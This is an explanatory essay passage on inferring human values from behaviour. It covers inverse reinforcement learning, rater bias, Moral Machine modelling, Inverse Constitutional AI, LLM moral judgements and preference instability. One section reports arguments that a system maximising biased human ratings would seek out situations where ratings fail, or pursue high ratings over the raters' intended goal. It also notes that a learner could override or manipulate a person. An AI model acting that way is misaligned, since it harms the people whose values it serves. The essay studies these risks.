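| Walkers choose better moves more often, but not always | 79.7% |
| Walkers plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Nothing about the rewards or how well walkers plan | 2.6% |

Without any assumption about rewards or competence, the learner recovered almost nothing of value, but it made the best predictions. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards the same, it correctly predicted 72% of a perfect walker's moves, compared with 60% to 64% for the versions in the other rows. Its planner and rewards together reproduced the walker's behaviour unusually well, but the rewards were useless as a guide to what the walker wanted.

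When the walker was perfect, the two successful methods, which learned the planner, led to 86.9% and 86.2% of the possible reward, compared with 98.1% for a hand-written planner. The neural network's errors in imitating planning therefore lost more reward than learning the biases gained, though Shah and colleagues expected better networks to reduce this loss. They tested only simulated walkers because they needed to know the true rewards.

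Both methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. A researcher could pay Ruth to estimate how many people each engineer made ill. Her goal would then be clear, and consistently lower numbers for the engineer who walked on would suggest a bias. But even if she estimated both correctly, she might still make a mistake only when she assigns blame. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

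Known goals are also harder to find in ethics than in other areas. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a study that estimated people's driving skill by assuming that they didn't want to hit obstacles. Few people would dispute that assumption. A comparable study of moral judgement would need cases where everyone already knew which verdicts Ruth's values supported.

#### Listening to what people say about their errors

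Ruth may later say, "I was too easy on the engineer who walked on." *Normative assumptions*, an essay on regret, proposes that a learner assume the regret people express is accurate. This would be a natural way to tell her values from her mistakes. A sequel with the same title asks why a learner should use regret but not other things people say about themselves.

But people also express regret to please someone or end an argument, and the choice blindness experiments showed that people can sincerely defend opinions they never held. A learner could ask Ruth when her regrets are usually genuine, but it would then have to trust her answers. It would also need an aim other than reducing regret, or it could succeed by persuading her never to reconsider anything.

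A learner that finds mistakes too readily is also dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. If it wrongly attributed omission bias to Ruth, it would override a value she really holds and count this as help.

### Slightly wrong models of behaviour

Suppose a learner settles on a planner anyway. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much the most common choices leave undetermined. The simplest assumes that people always act in the best way for their reward function. A second, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that better acts are more likely:

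P(act) ∝ e^(β × Q)

Here *Q* is the total reward a person can expect if she takes the act and then behaves as well as possible, and *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option. A third planner maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

If people follow either of the noisy planners, their behaviour reveals how their reward function ranks every possible policy in that environment, whereas a perfect planner's behaviour reveals only which policies are best. Noise helps because how often a person takes the second-best option shows how much worse she thinks it is.

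This good news applies only in the environment where the learner observed the person, and only if the planner is right. Suppose Ruth values tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's. Now add to her reward function 9 points for borrowing a ladder today and −10 for returning it tomorrow. The additions cancel, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so she behaves exactly as before and no observer could detect them. The same is true of 9,000 and −10,000. But a machine that used these larger numbers and valued tomorrow's rewards at 91% would value borrowing and returning the ladder at 9,000 − 9,100 = −100, and might try very hard to stop her from borrowing it.

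A learner that misjudges a person's patience can make the same kind of error in reverse. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that with any of the three standard planners, the slightest mistake about how a person discounts the future, or about the effects of the person's actions, can lead the learner to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Mistakes about discounting are hard to avoid because published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

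Small errors in recording behaviour can matter just as much. Suppose one person condemns harm that someone allows in 50.1% of cases, and another condemns it in 49.9%. Both are nearly indifferent, but the noisy planner would assign them opposite preferences, so a tiny miscount could reverse the preference inferred for either person. By contrast, a mistake about *β* is harmless, because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

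Skalse and Abate show what could go wrong but not how often it will. Their argument about miscounts covers only reward functions very close to indifference, which they suggest a learner could exclude. The learner could also exclude absurd reward functions, such as those that give enormous rewards for borrowing ladders, but it might exclude the person's true reward function too.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found that small biases chosen to do the most damage can cause arbitrarily large errors. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so better psychology would lead to better value learning. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions is obscure and that another usually fails,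 namely that a single reward function fits the data best. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions, since two functions with very small values can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

A person's beliefs are also unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour reveals an agent's world model, which includes both its beliefs about how events affect one another and the rewards it assigns. Behaviour only partly determines this model, so the paper considers which actions are possible across all the models that fit. For Ruth, this might mean a list of verdicts she could give about a new accident, some of which assume that she underestimates the danger of open valves.

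### Errors that raters share

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their outputs. Raters' random errors tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate, but errors that the raters share don't. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, discusses the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The model that best predicts their ratings will therefore reproduce these errors, and Yudkowsky argues that a machine that perfectly maximised such ratings would kill the people who gave them.

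Suppose that a thousand raters care only about harm, but omission bias makes them count allowed harm at a twentieth of its true weight. A model that learned their ratings perfectly would penalise the waterworks machine 1 point for diverting the water and making one person ill, but only 10/20 = 0.5 points for leaving the water alone and letting ten people fall ill, so the machine would not divert the water. Another million ratings would only make the model more confident, and a machine with more options would search for plans in which the harm resulted from inaction.

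One speaker in the dialogue doubts that this has to be disastrous, because a model of human values that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should lose only some value in some places. The other speaker agrees that an approximation is good enough if it is roughly right everywhere, but thinks that ratings are wildly wrong in some situations and that a powerful machine is likely to seek those situations out. His mild example is a visit to a theme park, where queues took up 95% of his time but only about 30% of his memory of the day. A machine that maximised his remembered enjoyment would have little reason to shorten the queues.

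The speakers also point out that Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the machine optimising hard for the ratings themselves. A system trained on ratings might instead acquire the goal the raters had in mind. The more pessimistic speaker thinks this is unlikely, because wherever the two goals differ in training, the system gets more reward by pursuing high ratings.

A learner can also model the raters' errors instead of copying them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers raters who see only part of what a system does and rate what they believe happened. If the learner knows how they form these beliefs, it can infer from their ratings how they would value what really happened. Some ambiguity may remain, because different values could have produced the same ratings.

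This would help if Ruth had excused the engineer because she thought the valve was stuck. The learner could work out how she would have judged him if she had known it turned easily. But if she knows that one turn would have kept ten people from getting sick, and still excuses him, she has no false belief for the learner to correct.

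## What learning systems extract from moral judgements

A large collection of verdicts can show which features of a case change people's verdicts, though no number of them can settle what Ruth values. The largest such collection comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when it couldn't save everyone. People in more than two hundred countries made roughly forty million decisions there.

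### Principles from fifteen million choices

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Each group was drawn from twenty types of character, such as a girl, a male doctor, a criminal or a dog. The researchers wanted a model that predicted the choices well and that a person could read.

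Their readable model gave each character a weight and added up the weights on each side. A side lost points if saving it required the car to swerve, and also if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. The difference between the two totals set the predicted odds that people would choose to save each side, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. With 22 weights, this model predicted 75.6% of choices in dilemmas it hadn't been fitted to. A neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers predicted 76.8%. Nobody can read principles from the network's numbers, but its higher accuracy meant that people's choices contained regularities the readable model had missed.

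An obvious way to find them is to look at the dilemmas where the readable model's predictions were furthest from people's answers, but the largest gap probably came from a recording error. In that dilemma, the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side, and 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did, and chance is very unlikely to explain such a difference across 649 answers. The readable model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, in line with the similar dilemmas, so there was nothing to learn from their apparent errors.

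This is a general problem with large datasets. If *y* is the recorded answer, *g* the readable model's prediction and *f* people's true tendency, then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

where σ² is the noise in the data. Researchers want to find the cases where *f* and *g* differ, but among many thousands of dilemmas the largest gaps between *y* and *g* mostly come from noise. A network trained on enough data gives a better estimate of *f* than the individual answers do. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the readable model with the network:

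1. Train the network and fit the readable model to the same choices.
2. List the dilemmas where their predictions differ most.
3. Work out what those dilemmas have in common, and add a principle for it to the readable model.
4. Fit the readable model again, and repeat until the two predict about equally well.

In the first round, many of the listed dilemmas set a person crossing illegally against an animal crossing legally. In one of them, 30% of 2,541 participants let the person die. The network had predicted 27%. The readable model had predicted 70%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference between a person and a pet. The researchers added a principle that favours humans over animals and, based on another cluster of dilemmas, one that favours the young over the old. The Moral Machine's designers had built these two contrasts and four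 others into the dilemmas, so the researchers also added the other four: more people over fewer, women over men, fit people over fat people, and high status over low status. Later rounds added principles about pregnant women and doctors, and combinations of the contrasts with the crossing signals.

| Model in the study by Agrawal and colleagues | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
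| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| Both, plus the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| Final readable model | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Together, the added principles raised accuracy by just 1.2 percentage points, although some reversed the model's verdict in whole classes of cases. A more conventional search, which started with over 1,500 features and feature combinations and discarded the unhelpful ones, reached only about 75.8% accuracy.

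Even a readable model can be misinterpreted if its weights are read one at a time. The final version normally saves an old man over a dog, although the dog has the higher weight (0.333 against 0.271), because humans get a separate bonus of 1.034 when the other side consists of animals. From those two weights alone, a reader would conclude that people care more about dogs than about old men.

The method also assumes that isolated exceptions are mistakes, because the network predicts each dilemma partly from similar ones. That was surely right for the four people and the cats. But if people sincerely made an exception for one rare combination of characters, the network might smooth it away, and the researchers would never see it.

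### Criminals and dogs

The principle that favours humans over animals improved the model overall but made it worse at predicting choices between criminals and animals. Visitors to the Moral Machine saved a criminal over a dog in 37% to 56% of cases, depending on who was in the car's path and whether the criminal was crossing legally. They saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man over a dog in 61% to 85% of cases. Agrawal and colleagues added a separate principle for criminals and called the pattern "criminal dehumanization".

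A search through millions of choices will find some patterns by chance, so the researchers tested three of theirs in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 people recruited online. Participants saved the criminal less often than the other men in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points, so the pattern is real. But in every version most participants (63% to 78%) still chose the criminal over the dog, which makes "dehumanization" a strong word for what the average participant did.

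The researchers considered two other explanations, that participants wanted to punish criminals or expected them to cause more harm in future. They think the model already allowed for both by giving criminals a low weight in every dilemma, so the extra penalty criminals received when weighed against animals must have another explanation. That follows only if the wish to punish and the expected harm count equally whether the criminal is weighed against a person or an animal. Someone who thinks the innocent should come before the guilty might apply this to a dog without doubting that the criminal is human.

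Suppose Hannah saves the dog. A researcher could tell her that the man stole a car at nineteen, served his sentence and now drives a bus. If she then saves him, the word "criminal" probably made her imagine somebody dangerous. If she still saves the dog, the label seems to matter to her. The experiments varied the crossing signal and the car's path, but not the crime. They established that the pattern is reliable, but Bert's revulsion at mixed marriages was reliable too, so reliability doesn't show that a judgement is sound.

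Another of the three patterns looks much more like an error. When there was no crossing signal, participants could not tell whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. In these cases they saved a large man in the car's path 15% of the time, compared with an average of 27% across the versions where he was clearly crossing legally or clearly crossing illegally. For a male athlete in the same position, the figures were 44% and 46%. The researchers suggest that participants wanted the person they valued less to be at fault, and took his position in front of the car as a sign that he was. If so, a learner that adopted the rule "large men without a signal count as lawbreakers" would be copying a rationalisation.

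In the third pattern, crossing illegally seemed to reduce children's protection less when no adult was with them. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant. However, the researchers' results table shows participants saving children more often when an adult was with them, the opposite of the Moral Machine data. Unless the table's columns are swapped, the experiment did not confirm the pattern.

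The final model contains a preference for saving more people, which most people would defend, and a preference for saving fit people over fat ones, which many would not want a car to follow. Both improve the model's predictions, and the method does not distinguish between them.

### From choices to written principles

Agrawal and colleagues had to spot and name each principle themselves. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to do this. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers for training. The inverse method starts from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers and looks for a short constitution that would reproduce those choices.

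A language model reads each pair and the person's choice, then proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, and the program counts how often the result matches the person's choice. It drops principles that contradict the person's choices more often than they match them, or that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs, and keeps the best few.

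To test a constitution, the researchers gave it to a language model and asked it to judge new pairs. On a standard set of human preferences, the model already agreed with people about as often without the constitution, so the researchers reversed all the human choices and derived a new one. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices with this constitution and 27% without it, so the principles had clearly captured some of the pattern in those choices. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitution, which shows that how well a written principle works also depends on the model that applies it.

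Findeis and colleagues describe a constitution as a "lossy" and non-unique compression of the data, meaning that it leaves things out and others might work equally well. The way the principles are produced also gives grounds to doubt that they are people's reasons. In a prompt printed in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), the language model is told which answer a person preferred and asked for principles "explaining why". Like Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, the model has to guess what influenced someone else's judgement. It will find a sensible reason for almost any choice, including one that the person made because the answer was on the left.

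Suppose Omar compares chatbot answers to medical questions and usually picks the one that tells the user to see a doctor. A program infers the rule "prefer answers that protect the user's health", which predicts 80% of his choices. But those answers also tend to be longer, and "prefer the longer answer" predicts 80% as well. More ratings of the same kind won't distinguish the two rules. The researcher needs pairs in which the short answer recommends a doctor and the long one doesn't, with the answers otherwise as similar as possible. If Omar consistently picks the long answer, length was driving his choices.

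The researcher could also remove the supposed reason, as with Victor and the clean plane. If Omar still rewards the advice to see a doctor when the question is about a paper cut, he may just like a cautious tone. Findeis and colleagues could check whether their method found the true principles only on artificial data, which they had generated from rules such as "prefer cats over dogs". The method often recovered something close to those rules, but real people's reasons are rarely so simple.

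Later methods learn from what people say about their reasons and principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) draws principles from the written justifications people gave for their choices and from their answers when asked which principles an AI system should follow. This helps when people know why they chose as they did, but otherwise the system learns their rationalisations.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a method that lets people correct what a model infers from their choices. In the paper's example, a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but a standard preference model could equally attribute the choice to Brown coming earlier in the alphabet. The method uses a language model to list reasons for and against many options and condense them into about ten named dimensions, such as privacy. After each choice,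 the person sees what the model would infer about them on a few of these dimensions and can accept, remove or change each inference. In an experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 people, restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and people's corrections improved them further. Participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of themselves.

Better predictions on new choices are some evidence that the corrections carried information. Participants' approval is weaker evidence, since people in the choice blindness experiments also accepted and defended wrong descriptions of their views. Participants can also correct only what appears on the screen, so if Omar's real concern is not among the ten dimensions, he has no way to add it.

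### What A-or-B questions leave out

All these methods start from choices between two options. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that such choices can completely hide a value, even the one that matters most to a person.

Suppose a machine will hand out two food parcels, and the candidates are Nora's brother Leo and a stranger. Nora cares mostly that each gets one, and slightly that her family does well. To put numbers on it, equality has a weight of 0.9 and is worth 1 if they get one each and 0 otherwise. Family has a weight of 0.1 and is worth the share of parcels that Leo gets. She would then score the two most relevant plans as follows:

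one each = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

both to Leo = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

The machine asks Nora, "Who should get the first parcel?" Equality doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on who gets the second. If the stranger gets the second, equality favours Leo, and if Leo gets it, equality favours the stranger just as strongly. These possibilities cancel out, so her slight preference for her family leads her to say Leo. She says Leo for the second parcel for the same reason. A learner that assumes each answer holds regardless of who gets the other parcel will conclude that Nora cares only about her family, and will give Leo both.

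Asking more questions of this kind doesn't help, because in the model Nora's answers would look the same whether equality had a weight of 0.9, 0.5 or 0, apart from differences that a learner could attribute to noise. Flanigan and Si show that a learner can miss proportional shares and equal treatment of similar people in the same way, because they are also requirements on the whole set of decisions.

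A person's judgements can also mislead a learner about the value behind them. Suppose Nora wants 55% of the parcels to go to one village and 45% to another. If she is asked about one parcel at a time, she slightly prefers the first village for each, so the learner sends every parcel there.

The proof assumes that Nora gives equal consideration to everything the machine might do with the other parcel, and that she ignores her earlier answers. Real people often take their earlier answers into account. After giving Leo the first parcel, Nora might well give the stranger the second, much as some participants in Bostyn's experiment with human volunteers switched so that the pain would be shared. Real answers may therefore contain some evidence of the hidden value, but a learner that scores each answer separately will treat that evidence as inconsistency.

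This is a problem for the Moral Machine too. Imagine that 80 out of 100 people want a car to treat men and women alike. When they must choose between saving one man and one woman, they pick at random. The other 20 always save the woman. Together, the 100 people save the woman 60% of the time, so the fitted model gives women a higher weight. A car that always saved the side with the higher score would then save the woman every time, although 80 of the 100 people wanted her sex to make no difference.

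Flanigan and Si also examine what happens when people can't decide. Someone who has to choose between her mother and a thousand strangers may be torn, while someone choosing between a plastic bag and an old sandwich may not care. A forced choice records both responses as ordinary preferences. Indecision is common. In transcripts of interviews about kidney allocation, 18 of 20 people showed signs of it in at least one of three decisions.

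They simulated people with five priorities. When torn or indifferent, these people tossed a coin, followed their top priority or favoured whoever most resembled themselves. Errors in the learned weights reached 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights were usually fine, losing at most 2.6% of the value at stake on average. In the worst cases they lost 17% to 39%, which is more worrying for a machine that may meet unusual cases or seek them out.

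Letting the simulated people say "I can't decide" made learning much faster. On a scale where the largest possible error is 2, one version of the learner got its error below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced choices, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people answered exactly as the learner assumed. An undecided answer is informative because it means the considerations on each side nearly balance or hardly matter. Real people might not report indecision as honestly as the simulated ones, since they could use the option to avoid a hard question.

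For values that concern the whole set of decisions, Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using their choices to estimate how much each priority matters. Nora could say that she wants the parcels shared, which no number of A-or-B questions could reveal. If she held a value of this kind but couldn't put it into words, neither method would detect it.

### Language models as judges

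Researchers have also trained language models to give moral verdicts directly. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios that tests whether a model can predict widely shared verdicts about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday conduct. A year later, Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million moral judgements. Delphi agreed with people about most ordinary cases, but users soon found that they could get it to approve of a terrible act it had condemned by adding that the act would make everybody happy. It had learned that happiness usually makes an act better, but it had not learned the exceptions.

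General-purpose chatbots have since taken over this role, and they don't simply copy human verdicts. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with people on moral dilemmas, including everyday ones adapted from internet posts. The models' answers favoured inaction more strongly than people's did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse depending on how the question was worded. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether the engineer at Ruth's waterworks should close the valve and when asked whether he should leave it open.

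An answer that depends on the wording of the question can't reflect a view about which outcome is better. The researchers compared models before and after chatbot fine-tuning, and the biases seemed to come from the fine-tuning. People's preference for inaction might therefore be a value, but its exaggerated form in these models probably has more to do with how companies train chatbots.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared 51,776 human verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas with an equal number from each model. The dilemmas came from an internet forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. When nearly all the forum's users agreed, so did the models. When users were evenly split, GPT models' approval rate differed from the users' by about 34 percentage points, because even the best models often gave the same verdict, usually approval, nearly every time.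 Models also differ from people in the reasons they give.

The researchers then used a language model to identify the values mentioned in each explanation. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions in the models' explanations, but 35.2% in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both, so the models mostly named values that people also name, but they named far fewer of the other values.

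Part of this gap is unsurprising, since thousands of different people will give more varied reasons than one model answering thousands of times. The comparison also covers only stated reasons, which may not have produced the verdicts. When Russo and colleagues gave models a sample of the values that people tend to mention for each topic, the models' verdicts matched human verdicts considerably better. This suggests that the models could use the wider range of values but didn't by default.

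*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of ten language models and 47 people with their choices. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, then chose between courses of action that each expressed one of those values. Questionnaire scores matched choices only loosely, with a correlation of 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. The models' choices were almost identical to one another and correlated at 0.99 with the human average. Two language models had written all the options, which may have made the models' choices more alike. People varied widely, and some pairs had nearly opposite priorities. A model can therefore match the human average almost perfectly and still predict a particular person's values poorly.

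### What is right and what people do

A language model that has learned only to imitate people might confuse what people do with what they think is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested this with stories in which someone witnesses a crime. The crimes were assault, fraud and burglary, ranging from minor to critical, and the culprit was anyone from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. Six models answered three questions about each case: is it right to report it, do people report it, and do you report it?

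The models nearly always said that reporting the culprit was right. They predicted that people would do so only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was a friend or relative. When a best friend was burgling a house, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini said that reporting him was right, but that loyalty would stop people from doing it. When asked what they would do themselves, the models mostly said they would report, in line with their moral judgements.

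These results don't show that the predictions were accurate. Four human annotators judged 80 of the cases, but only on whether someone *should* report the crime, not on whether people do. The gap also depended on the model's training. Of four versions of the open model OLMo, two classified reporting as right in about 80% of cases but predicted it in about 12%. Another predicted reporting more often than it classified it as right. All six models in the main study date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

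Even if a model perfectly reproduced the gap between what people say is right and what they do, this would not show that it grasps values apart from behaviour. People write differently when they discuss what is right than when they describe what their friends did, so a system that had learned only to predict text would also answer questions about the two differently. It would have separated what people say from what they do, both of which an observer can record.

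Suppose Clara finds out that her brother Victor has been padding his travel expenses, and she tells no one. A model might correctly predict that she would call reporting fraud right, and that she wouldn't report him. She may believe she ought to report him but lack the courage. Or she may believe that a sister should protect her brother, and have called reporting right because that is what people say about fraud. The model's explanation, that people stay silent out of loyalty, fits both cases, so we can't tell from it whether Clara values loyalty or whether loyalty stops her from acting on her values.

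A harder test would be to have the model predict what Clara will think later. Victor's employer might, for example, blame a junior colleague for the missing money. If the model could predict that Clara would regret her silence in that case, but not if the company had absorbed the loss, it would have learned something that was not evident from her principle or her conduct. Her regret would still be behaviour, however, and using it to infer her values would require assuming that it was better evidence of them than her silence.

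## Stable values, changed minds and noise

A learner can infer something about Clara's values from her regret only if the regret lasts. If she regrets her silence on Monday, defends it on Wednesday and regrets it again on Friday, a learner that asks once will get an answer that depends on the day. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, each person has a single reward function, however hard it is to find, but real people may have no settled value on some questions.

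Suppose Clara has to say which of two patients should get a kidney, an older man who has waited seven years or a young mother who has waited two. On Monday she picks the mother, and on Friday the man. There are several ordinary explanations:

- She finds them about equally deserving and picks more or less at random.
- She is tired on Friday and looks only at the waiting times.
- She has heard that most people pick the man.
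- She has thought about what seven years of waiting is like, and has changed her mind.
- She had no view until somebody asked, and each time built one from whatever the question brought to mind.

Averaging many answers cancels out random variation. But a learner should ignore Friday's answer if Clara was tired, and prefer it if she had learned something. If she had heard other people's views, it matters whether they intimidated her or made her notice a consideration she had missed. And if she formed her view only when asked, there was no earlier preference to recover.

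### Preferences formed by the question

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews two decades of evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. He borrows a joke in which one baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence mostly supports the third umpire's view.

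One of his examples involves a moral trade-off between two road safety programmes. X would save more lives than Y, but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people chose X. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. X cost $55 million, so someone who wrote in $40 million evidently thought X was not worth its price and should have chosen Y. By this reasoning, only 4% of this group preferred X.

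Slovic's explanation is that people making a choice go by the most important consideration, which is also the easiest to defend, whereas people filling in a number weigh lives against money. Both groups presumably cared about lives and money, but they seem to have lacked a settled rate of exchange between them. A learner trained on the choices would infer that people put a high price on a life, and one trained on the numbers would infer a much lower one. Each might be very good at predicting new answers of the kind it was trained on.

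Carelessness doesn't explain such reversals. In a Las Vegas casino, people chose between two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 and otherwise lost 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Of those who chose the first, safer bet, 87% then asked a higher price for the second. Two economists set out to discredit this finding but replicated it. In later experiments, repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency did eliminate the reversals, but people may have become consistent only because of that training.

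Some answers may not express even a temporary preference. Pollsters have long known that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this finding to the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. It reports 44 cases in one dataset in which the same person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored its neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

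Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as the absence of any preference and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. The scores alone don't distinguish the two, and the researchers relied heavily on the content to decide, reasoning that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. Their result that every inconsistency about generic content reflected a missing preference was therefore close to guaranteed.

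Unstable answers do not always cancel out. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The lower scores may mean that people without firm views are more permissive. They may also be partly an effect of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything 95 will look both strict and consistent. A developer who filtered out unstable raters might therefore be selecting strict ones.

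### The same patients, weeks apart

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people to allocate kidneys in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated six pairs of patients in every session. The larger of its two studies had 52 participants. When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, individuals almost never departed from their usual choice. On the three controversial pairs they did so 12% to 14% of the time, and only five participants were consistent on all six pairs.

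These departures were probably not slips. Participants saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests difficulty rather than haste.

*Moral Change or Noise?* describes a larger study by several of the same researchers. They analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, such as years of life gained, dependants, past crimes and the chance of rejecting the transplant. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in a different order and layout each time. The researchers measured how steadily a person answered each of these as

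response stability = times the person chose their more frequent option / times they saw the pair

If Clara picks the mother 8 times out of 10, her stability is 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but someone who decided all ten answers by coin toss would score about 0.62 on average, because ten tosses usually split unevenly.

On average, people gave their less frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Most people's choices were therefore far from random, but on the harder pairs a single answer was a rather poor guide to the next one.

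The measure does not depend on the order of the answers. Clara scores 0.5 whether she picks the mother five times and then the man five times, or alternates between them. The first pattern looks like a change of mind and the second like indecision.

Instability was also higher among people who considered more features and for pairs that a person's other answers suggested were close calls. The researchers conclude that the instability was not just random noise, but random noise would also produce the link with close calls. In the Bradley-Terry formula, someone whose scores for two patients differ by 2 picks the higher-scoring patient 88% of the time, and someone whose scores differ by 0.4 does so only 60% of the time, even if neither person's values change.

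### Changed models or too few answers

To find out whether people's way of deciding had changed, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session's 60 answers and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. They corrected for agreement by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two of Clara's models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, her model stability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The researchers then split participants at the median on each measure.

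| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from session to session | People | Proposed account of what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | The same, but from a more even mix of features |
| Varying | Steady | 55 | Very little, as they went on using many features |
| Varying | Shifting | 153 | The importance they gave to different features shifted a good deal |

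The table contains three proposed mechanisms: simplifying one's rule, applying a complicated rule inconsistently, and revising the weights. The evidence for the last is weaker than it looks. The researchers report that the measured shift in the weights rose strongly from session to session in the bottom group, but they measured it as a running total that can't fall. Only its size compared with the other groups is informative, and the researchers had put people in this group partly because those people's models disagreed.

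Sixty answers are also not many for estimating the importance of eight features, so two models of the same person could differ even if the person had not changed. Boerstler and colleagues had checked this in their own study by simulating participants who always followed a fixed list of priorities. These participants gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, then, if the waits were equal, to whoever had more elderly dependants, and so on down the list. They applied this rule to the pairs that real participants had seen and fitted a model to each session. Models of the same simulated participant agreed on only 88.6% of all possible pairs, compared with 79.6% for real participants.

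More than half of the disagreement between a real person's models could therefore arise without any change of mind. The remaining nine points may not reflect changes in how people decide either, because real people make random errors and the simulated participants made none. A fairer comparison would use simulated participants with fixed weights who make random errors as often as real people do. Correcting for chance agreement, as the larger study did, doesn't solve this problem.

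The one sign of real change is that, in the larger study, people's models agreed slightly less when more time had passed between sessions, though the correlation was only −0.12. Estimation error alone should not produce this pattern, because it should be about the same for any two sessions, however far apart.

Unstable people were harder to predict. The researchers trained small neural networks on each person's answers, and in one version the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. In three of four tests, a model trained on one session of the least stable group's answers also became less accurate as the group continued answering. Part of the extra error is unavoidable. If Clara picks the mother 80% of the time, a model that always predicts the mother will be wrong 20% of the time, however well it has captured what she cares about.

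People who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and the weights inferred from their choices was largest among those with the steadiest answers, who seemed to use few features but claimed to use more. The pattern was only just statistically significant, and did not appear when people ranked the features instead. It still contrasts with the accurate self-reports that Morris and colleagues collected about homes and films. Some people may have overstated how much they considered. But someone who decides by years of life and considers dependants only to break ties does care about dependants, even though they will rarely decide a case.

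### Tired, or clearer

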